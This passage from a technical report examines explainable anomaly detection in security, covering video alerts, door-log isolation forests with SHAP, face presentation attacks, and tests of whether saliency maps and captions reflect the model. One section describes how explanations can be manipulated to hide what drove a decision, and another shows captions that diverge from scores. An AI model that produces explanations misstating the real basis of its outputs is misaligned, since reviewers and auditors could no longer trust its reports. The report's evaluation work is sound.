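The other results are weaker. Another language model, given only the event text, correctly identified the type of crime from 13 options 27.9% of the time, though some categories, such as stealing and shoplifting, are hard to separate. The overlap between the times LATERN reported and the true times was only 35%, so an operator who watches just the suggested clip could miss the start of a fight. The splitting also starts with a complete recording, so a live system would have to apply it to the last few minutes and revise the event as it continues.

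### One alert, from camera to operator

Suppose a camera covers a car park, and the detector compares written descriptions as MLLM-EVAD does. At 22:14 it raises this invented alert.

| Part of the alert | What the operator receives |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.72, with an alert threshold of 0.70 |
| Clip | 30 seconds, starting ten seconds before the score crossed the threshold |
| Region | A box around one person and one car, which follows them through the clip |
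| Caption | "A person is crouching beside a parked car." Closest normal description: "A person is walking past a parked car." |
| Question | Is the person really crouching beside the car, and if so, does anyone need to respond? |

The anomaly score is the least useful part of the alert for the operator. It measures how far the activity is from normal, so a score of 0.72 doesn't mean a 72% chance of a crime. The highlighted region and caption help the operator find the person and check the description, but they can't show whether he is stealing a wheel or changing one on his own car.

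The screen should let the operator record which part of the question failed, because a single "false alarm" button would mix up problems that need different fixes. A committee that evaluated French trials of video analytics draws a similar distinction in a report published by Vie publique, a French government information site. In a technical false alarm, the reported event did not happen, so the detection needs to improve. In an operational one, the software correctly reported something that needs no response, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks, so the settings need to change.

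### How many alerts an operator can handle

For example, a site with 200 cameras that each raise one alert every two hours gets 100 alerts an hour. If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, one operator spends 50 minutes of every hour checking them. If each camera raises two alerts an hour, the site gets 400 and needs more than three operators to check them.

Reading the explanations also takes time. LATERN's event text averages about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words, which takes about ten seconds to read. Over 100 alerts, that adds 17 minutes and brings the total to more than an hour. The text has to save at least ten seconds of watching per alert to make up for the reading time, and none of the three papers tested whether it does with operators in a control room.

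Some independent field evidence comes from France, where several organisations tested video analytics in 2024 during events including the Paris Olympics. The software looked for preset situations, such as an abandoned object or a person in a forbidden area, so the results don't show how many false alarms a detector that learns normal activity would raise.

Abandoned objects were difficult. The national railway, SNCF, counted 270 alerts:

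| SNCF's abandoned-object alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| False, usually because of station furniture, reflections or puddles | 168 |
| Correct, but showing cleaning or maintenance equipment | 81 |
| Relevant to security | 21 |

Only about one alert in 13 was worth an operator's attention. If the 100 hourly alerts in the illustration were equally unreliable, the operator would spend 50 minutes to find about eight useful ones. The committee also reports that the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

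The committee found performance better for other uses, and broadly satisfactory for detecting people or vehicles entering forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. SNCF's five density alerts during the Games were all correct. But some operators deliberately chose settings that produced few alerts. The Paris transport operator, RATP, set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics.

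SNCF needed no extra staff to handle the alerts because early tests had produced so few. That is weak evidence of the workload at a site with more sensitive settings. The organisations rarely checked for missed events, which would have required people to watch the same footage. The committee had wanted staff to stage such events, for example by leaving a bag on a platform. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, later judged the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it.

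Operators in these trials saw the type of event but no mark on the image showing what had triggered the alert. Vie publique's report says such a mark could have helped them understand false alarms. RATP would have liked one, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without being influenced by the software. SNCF's concern is reasonable, but station furniture caused 94 of its 168 false alarms, and a box drawn around a bench would probably have let an operator dismiss the alert quickly.

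## Flagging and explaining unusual access to buildings and rooms

A video alert comes with footage, but a door alert may be a single line of text giving a badge number, a door, a time and a result. It doesn't show who was carrying the badge or why they were there, the two things a reviewer most needs to know.

### What a door log contains

SecurityInfoWatch's *From Entry Control to Risk Control* estimates that a typical mid-sized site produces tens of thousands of access records a week. *Security Log Analysis with Explainable Machine Learning* (Aronsson and Bengtsson, 2021) analyses a real log covering 671 people and 14 doors in one company building over 924 days.

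Of the log's 1,073,284 entries, 302,144 (about 28%) identified a badge holder. Most of the others recorded a door opening or closing, or someone pressing an exit button. People could leave through most doors without a badge, so the log showed when an employee came in but usually not when they left.

About one in 140 badge attempts ended in a refusal, and each refusal had a code. One code meant that the badge was not authorized for that door, and another meant that someone had blocked the badge. These codes are faithful explanations because they identify the rule that kept the door shut.

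### Events worth noticing

| Event | What the log shows | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Odd hours | A badge opens a door at 3 a.m. after months of daytime use | Overtime or an urgent repair |
| A new door | A badge opens a room it has never opened before | Covering for a colleague |
| One badge in two places | Two uses too far apart for the time between them | A door controller with the wrong time |
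| Possible tailgating | A badge opens an inner office but no outer door | A colleague held the front door |
| Repeated refusals | The same reader turns people away several times in a row | A faulty reader |

Simple rules can catch most of these cases. For example, a rule can flag a badge that opens two doors 60 km apart within 20 minutes, because its holder would have had to travel at at least 180 km/h. Security Management's *Impossible Travel Detection* notes that many companies couldn't run this check because their sites use disconnected systems, and that they rarely examine the records of authorised users.

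Tailgating means following another person through an open door. In an ASIS survey, 61% of organisations named it as their most common access problem, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Turning the tables on the tailgaters* (2025), an article that relies partly on a vendor's chief executive. Tailgating leaves no record of its own, so software has to infer it from gaps in access records. *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) flags an office that someone opened although its owner had no recorded entry to the building. *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating* (2019), by Cheh, Thakore and colleagues, infers tailgating from physical limits on how people can move around a site.

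A gap of this kind could occur because the office's owner followed a colleague in, someone else used the owner's badge, or the front-door reader failed. Camera footage of the front door would help reviewers tell which of these happened, so the alert should link to it.

Repeated badge refusals are just as ambiguous. Splunk's *Badge readers with abnormally high read failures*, a software vendor's guide, groups consecutive refusals at one reader into five-minute periods and lists the badges involved. The reader is probably broken if the list shows badges from six different employees, but if it shows the same badge six times, the problem is more likely to be the badge or the person holding it.

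### How an isolation forest scores a visit

Rules work less well when each detail is ordinary and only the combination is unusual. An isolation forest, a common detector for such cases, needs no examples of past break-ins. It measures how easily random cuts in the data separate one record from the rest.

The designer first turns each visit into numbers. The hour can be used almost unchanged, but the door number can't, because it is only a label. A better feature is how often the badge has opened that door in the past 90 days. Without features based on each badge's own history, the detector learns only what is unusual for the whole building and may flag the night cleaner every night.

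The basic method, which *RIFT* (2026) sets out, then works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of past visits, for example 256 of them.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a random cut between its lowest and highest values.
3. Divide the visits at the cut, and keep cutting each group in the same way until the visits are separate. This produces one tree.
4. Build many more trees from new samples.
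5. Send the new visit through every tree and average the number of cuts it passes.

Suppose a sample has five visits, at 3, 8, 9, 10 and 11 in the morning, and the only feature is the hour. A random cut between 3 and 11 has a five in eight chance of falling between 3 and 8, where it would isolate the 3 a.m. visit with one cut. Isolating the 9 a.m. visit takes at least two cuts.

The score is

score = 2^(−h / c),

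where *h* is the average number of cuts for this visit and *c* is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 visits. A visit isolated after four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 cuts scores 0.44. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021), which tested the method on beehive data, treats scores close to 1 as anomalies and scores near or below 0.5 as normal. Like a video anomaly score, this number isn't a probability.

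### Dividing the score among the features

A reviewer who sees only the score has nothing to check. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the score among the features, and SHAP is a widely used method for calculating them.

Suppose the accountant opens the records room at 3 a.m. The detector uses only two features, and the operator has rescaled its scores so that a typical visit gets 0.10.

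| Features the detector receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Hour only | 0.30 |
| Door only | 0.40 |
| Hour and door | 0.80 |

To leave out a feature, the software replaces it with values from ordinary visits and averages the results. The credit each feature gets depends on the order in which the software adds them:

- If the hour comes first, it adds 0.20 and the door then adds 0.50.
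- If the door comes first, it adds 0.30 and the hour then adds 0.40.

Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders. This is (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 for the hour and (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40 for the door. The two values add up to the rise of 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80.

The reviewer can now read "mostly the door, then the hour" and start by asking what the accountant wanted in the records room. But the two values don't show how much of the score comes from the combination. The hour alone adds 0.20 and the door alone adds 0.30, while another 0.20 comes only from the two together. The calculation splits that last 0.20 equally between them, so "this door at this hour" would describe the alert better.

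For *M* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where *S* runs over every set of the other features and *f* is the score. Five features have 32 combinations, but 50 have more than a quadrillion, so software usually estimates the values. Aronsson and Bengtsson found that their estimates varied from run to run, and averaged 100 runs for each visit in their overall charts. Without some averaging, a reviewer who reopened an alert might see different reasons for it.

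The values also depend on which visits count as ordinary. The hour contributes a lot to the accountant's score if the comparison group is office staff, but almost nothing if it is night cleaners. The screen should therefore show the comparison group.

### Whether the visit was authorised

Shapley values explain the score, but the score doesn't show whether the accountant had permission to be there. The door's Shapley value would be 0.40 whether the accountant was stealing files or fetching them for an auditor. Sun, Versteeg and colleagues (2016), who applied an extended isolation forest to a company's user data, say that an alarm can be combined with other information to determine whether the behaviour was unauthorised or malicious.

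Information that explains unusual access is often easy to get. A rota may show that the accountant was working overtime, or a work order may explain why an electrician opened a server room. If neither exists, a supervisor can call the employee, and may learn that the employee is at home and someone else has the badge. A more detailed breakdown of the score could not show this, because it only rearranges data from the log.

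Paperwork can also help flag unusual access to health records. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) cites misuse-detection research that treats access across healthcare providers as a warning sign when nobody has documented a referral. That research concerns computer access, and hospitals probably record referrals more thoroughly than most offices record why someone entered a room. Still, checking the rota before raising an alert could spare reviewers some pointless cases.

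A rota shows that an employee was supposed to be in the building, but not that they had a good reason to open a particular room. An employee who is stealing will probably have an excuse ready for the phone call, so a reviewer should check it with the person who supposedly gave permission.

### Evidence from real buildings

There is little published evidence on physical access, and Aronsson and Bengtsson's study is one of the more detailed. They sorted employees into four groups by their habits and trained neural networks to reproduce normal visits. They counted a visit as an anomaly if a network reproduced it badly, and used SHAP to show which features had contributed to the error.

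This reduced the number of events to inspect by 95.6%. The building averaged about 327 badge events a day, so a reviewer would be left with about 14. But nobody had labelled the log, so the study can't show how many of the 14 deserved attention or how many real problems were among the rest. Based on a review by an industry security expert, the researchers report that the explanations helped show what had caused an anomaly. This is encouraging, but the review didn't measure whether the explanations help reviewers make better decisions.

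Two entries from the results show why labels matter. Both were made at the main entrance by badge holders from a group that mostly worked normal hours. The system flagged one at 2:57 on a Friday morning, 95 seconds after the badge's previous use. It treated the other as normal, though it was at 3:36 on a Wednesday morning, almost 16 hours after the badge's previous use. The short gap may have mattered more than the hour, and a guard would have been wrong to expect the system to report every night-time visit.

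Poh, Lee and colleagues, in *Physical Access Log Analysis*, tested a different method at a company with more than 5,000 employees and 300 doors. They grouped people by job and movements, then flagged those furthest from the centre of their group. They used three months of data to learn normal behaviour and describe three people flagged on one day in July 2018:

- One badge had far more uses than its peers. It turned out to be a temporary pass that several visitors had shared, and it could open a highly restricted area. The company tightened its tracking of temporary passes.
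- Another user came in only at certain hours. The researchers suggest outside assignments, a special task or poor performance as possible reasons, but did not establish which was right.
- The third had come in on days without any assigned duties, which prompted a review of access outside working shifts.

The duty roster made the third case easy to interpret, but the second could not be resolved without further enquiries. The researchers, most of whom worked for the security company Certis, estimate that the method would cut the effort of finding suspicious access by 30% to 50%. They do not report what share of suspicious access the method misses. It flags a fixed number of people, so it will flag someone even on a day when nothing is wrong.

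Other studies cover narrower problems. In *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (2019), Cheh, Thakore and colleagues combined door logs from railway stations with the building layout to detect suspicious movement. *Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Log Data of Physical Access Control Systems* (2022) reports a proof of concept that detected stolen and cloned cards.

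### Evidence from computer logs

Most recent research on insider threats uses computer activity, and its standard dataset is CERT, from Carnegie Mellon University. According to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), the data are synthetic, and one popular version simulates 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, over 17 months. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM with Explicit and Implicit Graph* (2025) lists logons, file access, emails and device connections as events, but not door access.

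*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested an isolation forest on that version. The forest scored 0.609 on F1, which combines the share of flagged users who are malicious with the share of malicious users who are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. A baseline of rules and thresholds scored 0.491 and raised about 80 false alarms a day. The researchers' own system, which combined evidence from behaviour, email and sequences of events, raised about six. This supports checking an alert against other records, but the paper wrongly describes the data as real. The same detector would also produce a lower share of correct alerts at a company with far fewer than 70 malicious employees per 1,000.

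Synthetic data can make odd hours look like a better sign of a threat than they are. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), normal employees log in during the morning and sometimes again around midday. Malicious employees also log in between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. on about 45% of their active days. A detector could do well on this data by treating every late login as a threat, but that rule would fail in a building where cleaners and on-call engineers work at night.

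The evidence on explanations is also mixed. Eriksson and Grov interviewed computer security analysts for *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2023) and concluded that methods such as SHAP can give them valuable insights. The 2026 health-record study used SHAP with an isolation forest and found that a mismatch between healthcare providers contributed most to the scores. But its figures for that contribution are hard to reconcile, with an average size of about 0.6 but values clustered around −4 and above +4. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), only one of five repeat runs on CERT data replicated an earlier supported result.

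### A photograph or mask at the camera

Entry by face recognition adds errors that a badge reader can't make. The system may admit a stranger who resembles an employee or refuse an employee whose face is in shadow. A site that relies on complaints to find these errors will hear mainly about wrongful refusals, because a stranger who is let in won't complain.

Someone can also hold up a photograph of an employee or wear a mask, which researchers call a presentation attack. *Kasia Hanson analyses identity and access management in 2026* notes that photographs have fooled more basic systems. A saliency map does little to expose this attack because the photograph does show the employee's eyes and nose, so the map can explain the match correctly even when the system has admitted a stranger.

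The system needs a separate check for whether a live person is in front of the camera. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) uses two standard error rates: the share of attacks accepted as genuine and the share of genuine faces rejected as attacks. If 2,000 employees enter each day and the check wrongly rejects 1% of them, it produces 20 false alarms a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If there is one real attack that year, a guard who is used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss that warning too.

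Good test results may not carry over to a new kind of attack. According to *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026), a group of widely used public datasets consists mostly of printed photographs and screen replays. The nylon mask study created a new dataset because earlier research had not covered its type of mask. A buyer should ask which attacks the vendor tested and whether they included masks.

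The alert should distinguish "possible photograph" from "weak face match", because the guard must respond to them differently. For a possible photograph, a guard at the door can look at what the person is holding. A remote reviewer needs a wider camera view, since a tight crop of the face may hide the edge of the paper or phone.

### The person refused at the door

An employee who is refused entry needs another way to prove who they are. The guard might ask for a badge and a PIN, compare the person with the photograph in the staff record, or call a manager on a number from the company directory. The screen at the door can show how to fix a poor image, but if someone has reported the badge stolen, only the guard should see that reason for the refusal.

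The fallback must be about as secure as the face check, or an intruder can fail it on purpose and talk their way past the guard. The site should look for employees whom the system repeatedly refuses. They may need a better enrolment photograph, and if they mostly belong to one demographic group, the algorithm or threshold may be at fault.

Queues make careful checks harder. Suppose 600 people arrive in half an hour, the system refuses 2% of them, and each fallback check takes two minutes. One guard can just about manage the 12 checks, which take 24 minutes. If bad lighting doubles the refusal rate, the guard needs 48 minutes to check 24 people, and the last person gets in about 18 minutes after the rush ends.

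The guard then has a strong reason to wave people through. Almost everyone waiting is a genuine employee, they can all see the delay, and a wrongly admitted stranger may never be discovered. There is little in the research on access logs about how guards behave in this position, so it is unclear how often they wave people through. A site can reduce the pressure by moving refused people out of the main queue and bringing in a second guard at busy times. It should also log every manual admission with the guard's reason, because the door log would otherwise show only a refusal followed by a door opening.

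## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Saliency maps and written captions need to be tested because, unlike the refusal codes in a door log, they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Even a careful reader can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds right, and not whether it shows what the output depended on.

Suppose a video detector flags a clip because the camera shook, and the caption says that a man is climbing a fence. If a man is climbing the fence, the caption is accurate and plausible but unfaithful, because he isn't why the detector flagged the clip. Developers can also encourage plausibility without meaning to. Hannan and colleagues designed VerLM's training text to mimic human explanations, which rewards the model for sounding like a person. A faithful explanation also does not make the output correct. For lookalikes, CorrRISE's maps seemed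 to explain a high score properly even though the match was false.

A buyer or auditor can run three tests, in this order:

| Test | What the tester needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | The model's weights | The explanation hardly changes |
| Deletion | Scores for altered images | Deleting the highlighted part matters no more than deleting a random part |
| Counterfactual | Scores for edited or restaged scenes | The supposed cause changes and the score doesn't |

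### Randomising the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in 2018 in which the tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. This erases what the model learned about faces or fights, so an explanation based on that learning should change greatly. If a heat map looks much the same as before, it was probably highlighting something in the picture, such as a person's outline.

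In *When, Where, and Why*, Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran a randomisation test on their own model, which answers questions about faces in video. Their explanation ranks the frames of a clip by how much each one affected the answer. They randomised more and more layers of the language model and compared each new ranking with the original. The correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation, ended between −0.12 and −0.22, so the original rankings did depend on what the model had learned.

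Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. A map could pass and still highlight the wrong region. The tester also needs the model's weights, so in practice a buyer has to ask the vendor for the results or pay an auditor whom the vendor trusts with them.

For written captions, the tester should randomise only the part of the system that produces the score. If a separate model writes the captions from the video alone, the scores will become meaningless but the captions won't change. This shows that the captions don't explain the scores.

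### Deleting what the explanation highlights

If a saliency map marks the eyes as important to a match, covering the eyes should lower the similarity score. This test requires only the scores, so a buyer can often run it without access to the model's internals.

The result can mislead because the altered image may be unlike any image in the training data. Suppose two photographs score 0.62, and blacking out the highlighted area of one lowers the score to 0.30. This drop is weaker evidence for the map than it appears, because few training photographs have a black rectangle across the face, and the network may produce an odd template for any image that does. If blacking out an equally large area elsewhere on the face lowers the score to 0.35, only 0.05 of the drop depends on which area the map highlighted.

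Deleting part of an image can also leave a clue about what was there. If the tester removes a person from a frame and leaves a person-shaped hole, the detector may still respond to the shape. The score then stays high, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the person didn't affect it.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) reviews several attempts to solve these problems. One method, ROAR, retrains the model on images with the same areas deleted, so that it has already been trained on images with deletions. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a retrained model instead of the one the buyer will use. Another method, ROAD, fills the deleted areas with estimated pixel values. The simplest safeguard is to delete random regions of the same size and compare the results.

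Kataria and colleagues blurred the frame their method ranked highest and, separately, the tenth of that frame that received the most attention. Blurring the frame had 1.28 to 1.76 times the effect of blurring random frames, and blurring the region had 1.44 to 1.93 times the effect of blurring random regions. A buyer also needs the rates behind such ratios. If blurring the highlighted region changes 2% of answers and blurring a random one changes 1.2%, the ratio of 1.67 looks good, but the highlighted region rarely decides the answer.

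### Changing the supposed cause

A counterfactual test changes the factor the explanation names and keeps everything else the same. Door logs are the easiest to test because an auditor can edit a single field. In the earlier example, the accountant's 3 a.m. visit to the records room scored 0.80. Changing the time to an ordinary hour lowers the score to 0.40. Changing the door to an ordinary one instead lowers it to 0.30, which agrees with an explanation that ranks the door first. To test a camera system, staff can film the same person crouching beside a car and then standing beside it.

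Written explanations need a second check, which is whether the text mentions the things that affect the output most. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of everyday photographs. In each pair, editing software had removed one object, such as a backpack. The researchers asked a model the same question about both images and measured how far its answer probabilities moved:

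shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit. If a model first gives "yes" 70%, "no" 20% and "unclear" 10%, and then 40%, 45% and 15%, the shift is half of 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

The correlation between mentions and shifts was weak. It averaged 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models explained themselves after answering, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first. This is surprising, because a reason written after a verdict can't have influenced it. Such a reason can still name the right evidence, so a buyer can't infer faithfulness from whether a system writes its reason before or after its verdict.

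The same study shows how a vendor could make a weak result look strong. The models scored between 86% and 96% on a simpler yes-or-no version of the test, which counts a failure only when removing an object changes the top answer and the explanation never mentions that object. The top answer seldom changes. In a sample of 500 images, one model changed its answer 9.4% of the time, so it would have scored 90.6% even if its explanations had never mentioned the removed object.

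The researchers also checked whether editing affected the answers by having the software reproduce each image without removing anything. In the same sample, this caused an average shift of 0.035, compared with 0.096 when the object was removed. When the model reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138. Removing objects clearly had an effect, but without this control, a tester would have attributed some changes caused by the editing to the object. Staged footage avoids this problem because it doesn't need editing.

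Training a model to write explanations may not make them faithful. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) examines text that names the facial movements behind an emotion label. The researchers switched off one movement at a time inside the model and checked whether the text stopped naming it. Adding a text generator brought back plausible but unfaithful reasons, so they made the generator strongly suppress the names of inactive movements. A vendor could apply the same idea to alerts by letting the caption name only what the detector measured.

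### An audit of six video detectors

Video anomaly detectors are harder to test by editing pictures, because most of them never read the pixels. An encoder first converts the video into features, which are long lists of numbers, and the detector scores those. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore alter the features. Their audit, Explain The Unexplainable (ETU), works as follows:

1. A network predicts from the features a graph of what the video shows. The graph links agents to actions and actions to outcomes, for example police officers to an arrest and the arrest to a restrained person. The network learned to do this from graphs that a vision-language model had written.
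2. The auditor deletes or replaces part of the graph.
3. A second network adds noise to the original features and then removes it, using the edited graph as a guide. This produces features for a version of the video without the deleted content.
4. The detector, which the auditor leaves unchanged, scores the rebuilt features.
5. The auditor compares its AUC with the AUC it gets on features rebuilt from the complete graph.

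The main audit covers six detectors on UCF-Crime. One edit deletes every outcome together with the actions and agents that led to it. Another deletes the same number of items at random, as a control. A third replaces the video's content with unrelated content. The table gives the AUC points each detector lost, so a negative number means a small improvement.

| Detector | Outcome chains deleted | As many random items deleted | Content replaced |
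|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 6.8 | −1.5 | 37.5 |
| UR-DMU | 5.2 | −0.7 | 4.0 |
| RTFM | 6.8 | 0.9 | 16.5 |
| DSANet | 4.2 | −1.2 | 37.5 |
| VadCLIP | 6.5 | 1.1 | 22.6 |
| GlanceVAD | 5.1 | 0.4 | 31.8 |

Rebuilding the features from the complete graph lowered scores by at most 0.3 points, so rebuilding doesn't explain the losses. The size of the change doesn't explain them either, since the random deletions moved the features about as far as the targeted ones. The difference between targeted and random deletions was statistically clear for all six detectors, but its size is uncertain. For VadCLIP, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 22.8 points.

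The last column shows differences between detectors with similar benchmark scores. DSANet and UR-DMU have AUCs of 89.4% and 85.1%, but replacing the content lowered DSANet's score by 37.5 points and UR-DMU's by only 4.0. A buyer would want to know what UR-DMU was still relying on after the content was replaced.

The random deletions also exposed a faulty version of the audit. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained another copy of the second network to make features without the outcome chains look different from the originals. With that copy, deleting random items lowered RTFM's score by 42.5 points, while deleting the outcome chains did not lower it at all. The detector was reacting to unusual features, regardless of what had been removed. Without the random control, DSANet's 42.8-point loss with the same copy would have looked like an important finding.

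ETU has several limits, most of which its designers state themselves:

- **It can't detect reliance on the background.** The designers trained the graph network to ignore background items, so deleting them has almost no effect by design. This is a serious gap, because Liu and Ma found in 2019 that anomaly detectors use the background of a scene as a cue.
- **The main result depends on that training.** It also taught the network to treat the outcome chains as important, using labels that showed which training videos were anomalous. When the designers left it out, deleting outcome chains had no more effect than deleting random items.
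- **The size of the loss depends on a setting.** With less noise in step 3, deleting the outcome chains cost 0.4 to 1.1 points, and with more it cost 10.8 to 19.4. The figures can compare two deletions at one setting, but they don't measure how much a detector relies on outcomes in general.
- **The graph depends on the model that wrote it.** Three vision-language models largely agreed about what was in a video but disagreed about what had caused what.
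- **It describes a detector, not an alert.** Results for single videos were erratic. With a seventh, older detector, deleting "man" barely affected one scene of a film but cut performance in another from 0.60 to 0.40.

An auditor could therefore use ETU to choose between detectors or to check a vendor's general claims about one, but an operator couldn't use it to find out why a particular alert went off.

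### A caption that changes while the score stays still

Holmes-VAU gives a video an anomaly score and a written explanation. ETU can't audit systems like this because the score doesn't come from the features that ETU alters. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev instead changed the prompt, telling Holmes-VAU to ignore a person in a robbery video. The explanation changed but still mentioned that person, and the scores stayed nearly the same.

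They repeated this with two more videos. In the earthquake video, the normal caption reported a sudden car accident, while the score stayed below 0.2. When the prompt asked what would be unusual without the earthquake, Holmes-VAU described an ordinary street, and the score again barely moved. In the other video, it gave a tornado as the cause even when the prompt asked about the scene without wind.

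The score stayed the same when the prompt changed, as it should if the detector measures the video, which still showed the robbery. The examples show that the caption can change while the score doesn't, and that the two can disagree, as they did over the car accident. Three videos are too few to show how often this happens. They also don't show what the score depended on, because testing that would require changing the video.

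Some designs do not separate the explanation from the score. VERA feeds its learned questions into the score, and MLLM-EVAD calculates its score from the same sentence that the operator reads. A tester can therefore change the text in these systems and expect the score to change.

### Invented details and shortcuts

A vision-language model can describe something that isn't in the picture, or base its decision on one feature and describe another in its explanation. Research on faces has found both problems. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* cites earlier work in which models became more accurate when given a face recognition system's score and decision, but they also referred to facial attributes that were invented or that nobody could verify.

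The models in the fusion study may have relied on cues other than facial features. The researchers prompted them to consider features such as the eyes, nose and jawline, and to ignore background and clothing, but gave them uncropped photographs because these models had done better in earlier work with more of the surroundings visible. A model that follows the prompt will write about eyes and noses even if hair or a collar influenced the score. An auditor could check for this by cropping the photographs or swapping the backgrounds, and seeing whether the score changes while the explanation stays the same.

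Models also miss small details. In *FORGE*, Kundu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models asked to explain manipulated faces wrote fluent descriptions but overlooked local signs such as asymmetric eyes. They blame the training of the models' vision encoders, which rewards summarising a whole image, and say that larger models don't solve the problem. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compares the parts of an image that models attend to with the text they generate. In some cases the model barely attended to the relevant area, and in others it attended to the evidence but wrote a plausible explanation that contradicted it.

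Some invented details are easier to spot than others. In examples from *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), everyone rejected a claim that a boy in a photograph had a toy gun, but only 40% rejected a claim that his pacifier was a blue sweet. Only 20% rejected a false claim that a boat was wooden. These results come from single images, but they suggest that an operator will catch an imaginary weapon more readily than a real phone described as a knife.

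In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) asked six models whether face images were real or generated, then checked 48 written answers from each. They found no invented details and concluded that the models seemed to be reasoning genuinely about the images. This result is a reason not to assume that every explanation contains fabrications. However, the answers covered only ten images, and only one person checked them, which the researchers acknowledge as a risk. The study also counted a detail as invented only if the verdict was correct, so it could not record inventions in the 3 to 20 wrong answers that each model gave. Even if the details were accurate, that would not show that the verdict depended on them.

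Salamon and colleagues separately tested whether Gemini was taking a shortcut, recognising fakes by the invisible watermark that Google's image generator embeds. Gemini's accuracy was about 10% lower on images with the watermark than on those without it, the opposite of what the shortcut would produce. But they had removed the watermark by passing the images through another image generator, which may have added flaws of its own. Passing unwatermarked images through the same generator would have helped to separate the effect of those flaws from the effect of removing the watermark.

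### Explanations that someone has manipulated

People can also cause these failures deliberately. In 2019 Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image could make a saliency map show almost any chosen pattern while the model's output stayed nearly the same. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that based their decisions on race and found that two popular explanation methods, one of them SHAP, often attributed those decisions to harmless features instead.

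A vendor might do this to make a product look fairer than it is, and an intruder might do it to mislead whoever investigates an alert. It doesn't require a sophisticated attack when a separate model writes the captions, because a vendor could reword them to sound more careful without changing any scores, perhaps just because customers prefer them that way.

Buyers should test the version they will install, using images that the vendor hasn't seen, and repeat the tests after each update. At least some of those images should be ordinary footage from the site, because software could perform well on obvious test material but differently in use. Checking whether a system treats people equally requires comparing its errors across groups, because an explanation that names only harmless causes is not evidence of equal treatment.

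### What an unfaithful caption is good for

Someone running a control room might fairly object that operators don't need to know how a detector works. If an alert comes with a two-minute clip and a caption saying that a man is climbing the fence at 1:40, the operator can use the caption to find that moment and see within seconds whether the caption is right.

That use requires captions that point to the right time and place. A buyer should measure this directly rather than infer it from faithfulness, since a caption can have either quality without the other. Captions can also be dangerous because they draw attention away from everything they leave out. Suppose a caption mentions only a man at the fence, but the detector reacted to a second man by the gate. An operator who checks the fence and finds a maintenance worker may close the alert without seeing the second man. Operators should not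 dismiss an alert just because the caption sounds innocent.

An unfaithful caption gives no reason to trust the detector's score, and agreement between the two counts as confirmation only if someone has tested the captioning model as a second detector. The caption doesn't help with repairs either. If it mentions an abandoned bag but the detector reacted to a reflection in a puddle, an engineer who relies on it will try to fix the wrong fault. An organisation also can't use the caption to tell a person why the system singled them out. The screen should label it "description of the clip" instead of "reason for the alert".

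The objection also applies mainly to video. A reviewer checking a face match already has both photographs in view, so a sentence about similar eyes and noses saves no searching. If the sentence also doesn't show what the score depended on, the reviewer would do better to skip it and compare the faces.

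## How well reviewers catch errors, and what they should be shown

Most people find it hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) write in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that average accuracy is often only 70% to 80%. They cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. Reviewing an algorithm's matches is even harder, because the algorithm has already discarded the pairs that look obviously different.

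### An experiment with 801 reviewers

In October 2026, Edakoth and colleagues published an experiment on how well people handle these harder pairs. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds for false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds mark off three bands of scores. Two strangers who score in the top band would count as a match even at the threshold for a false match rate of one in 100,000.

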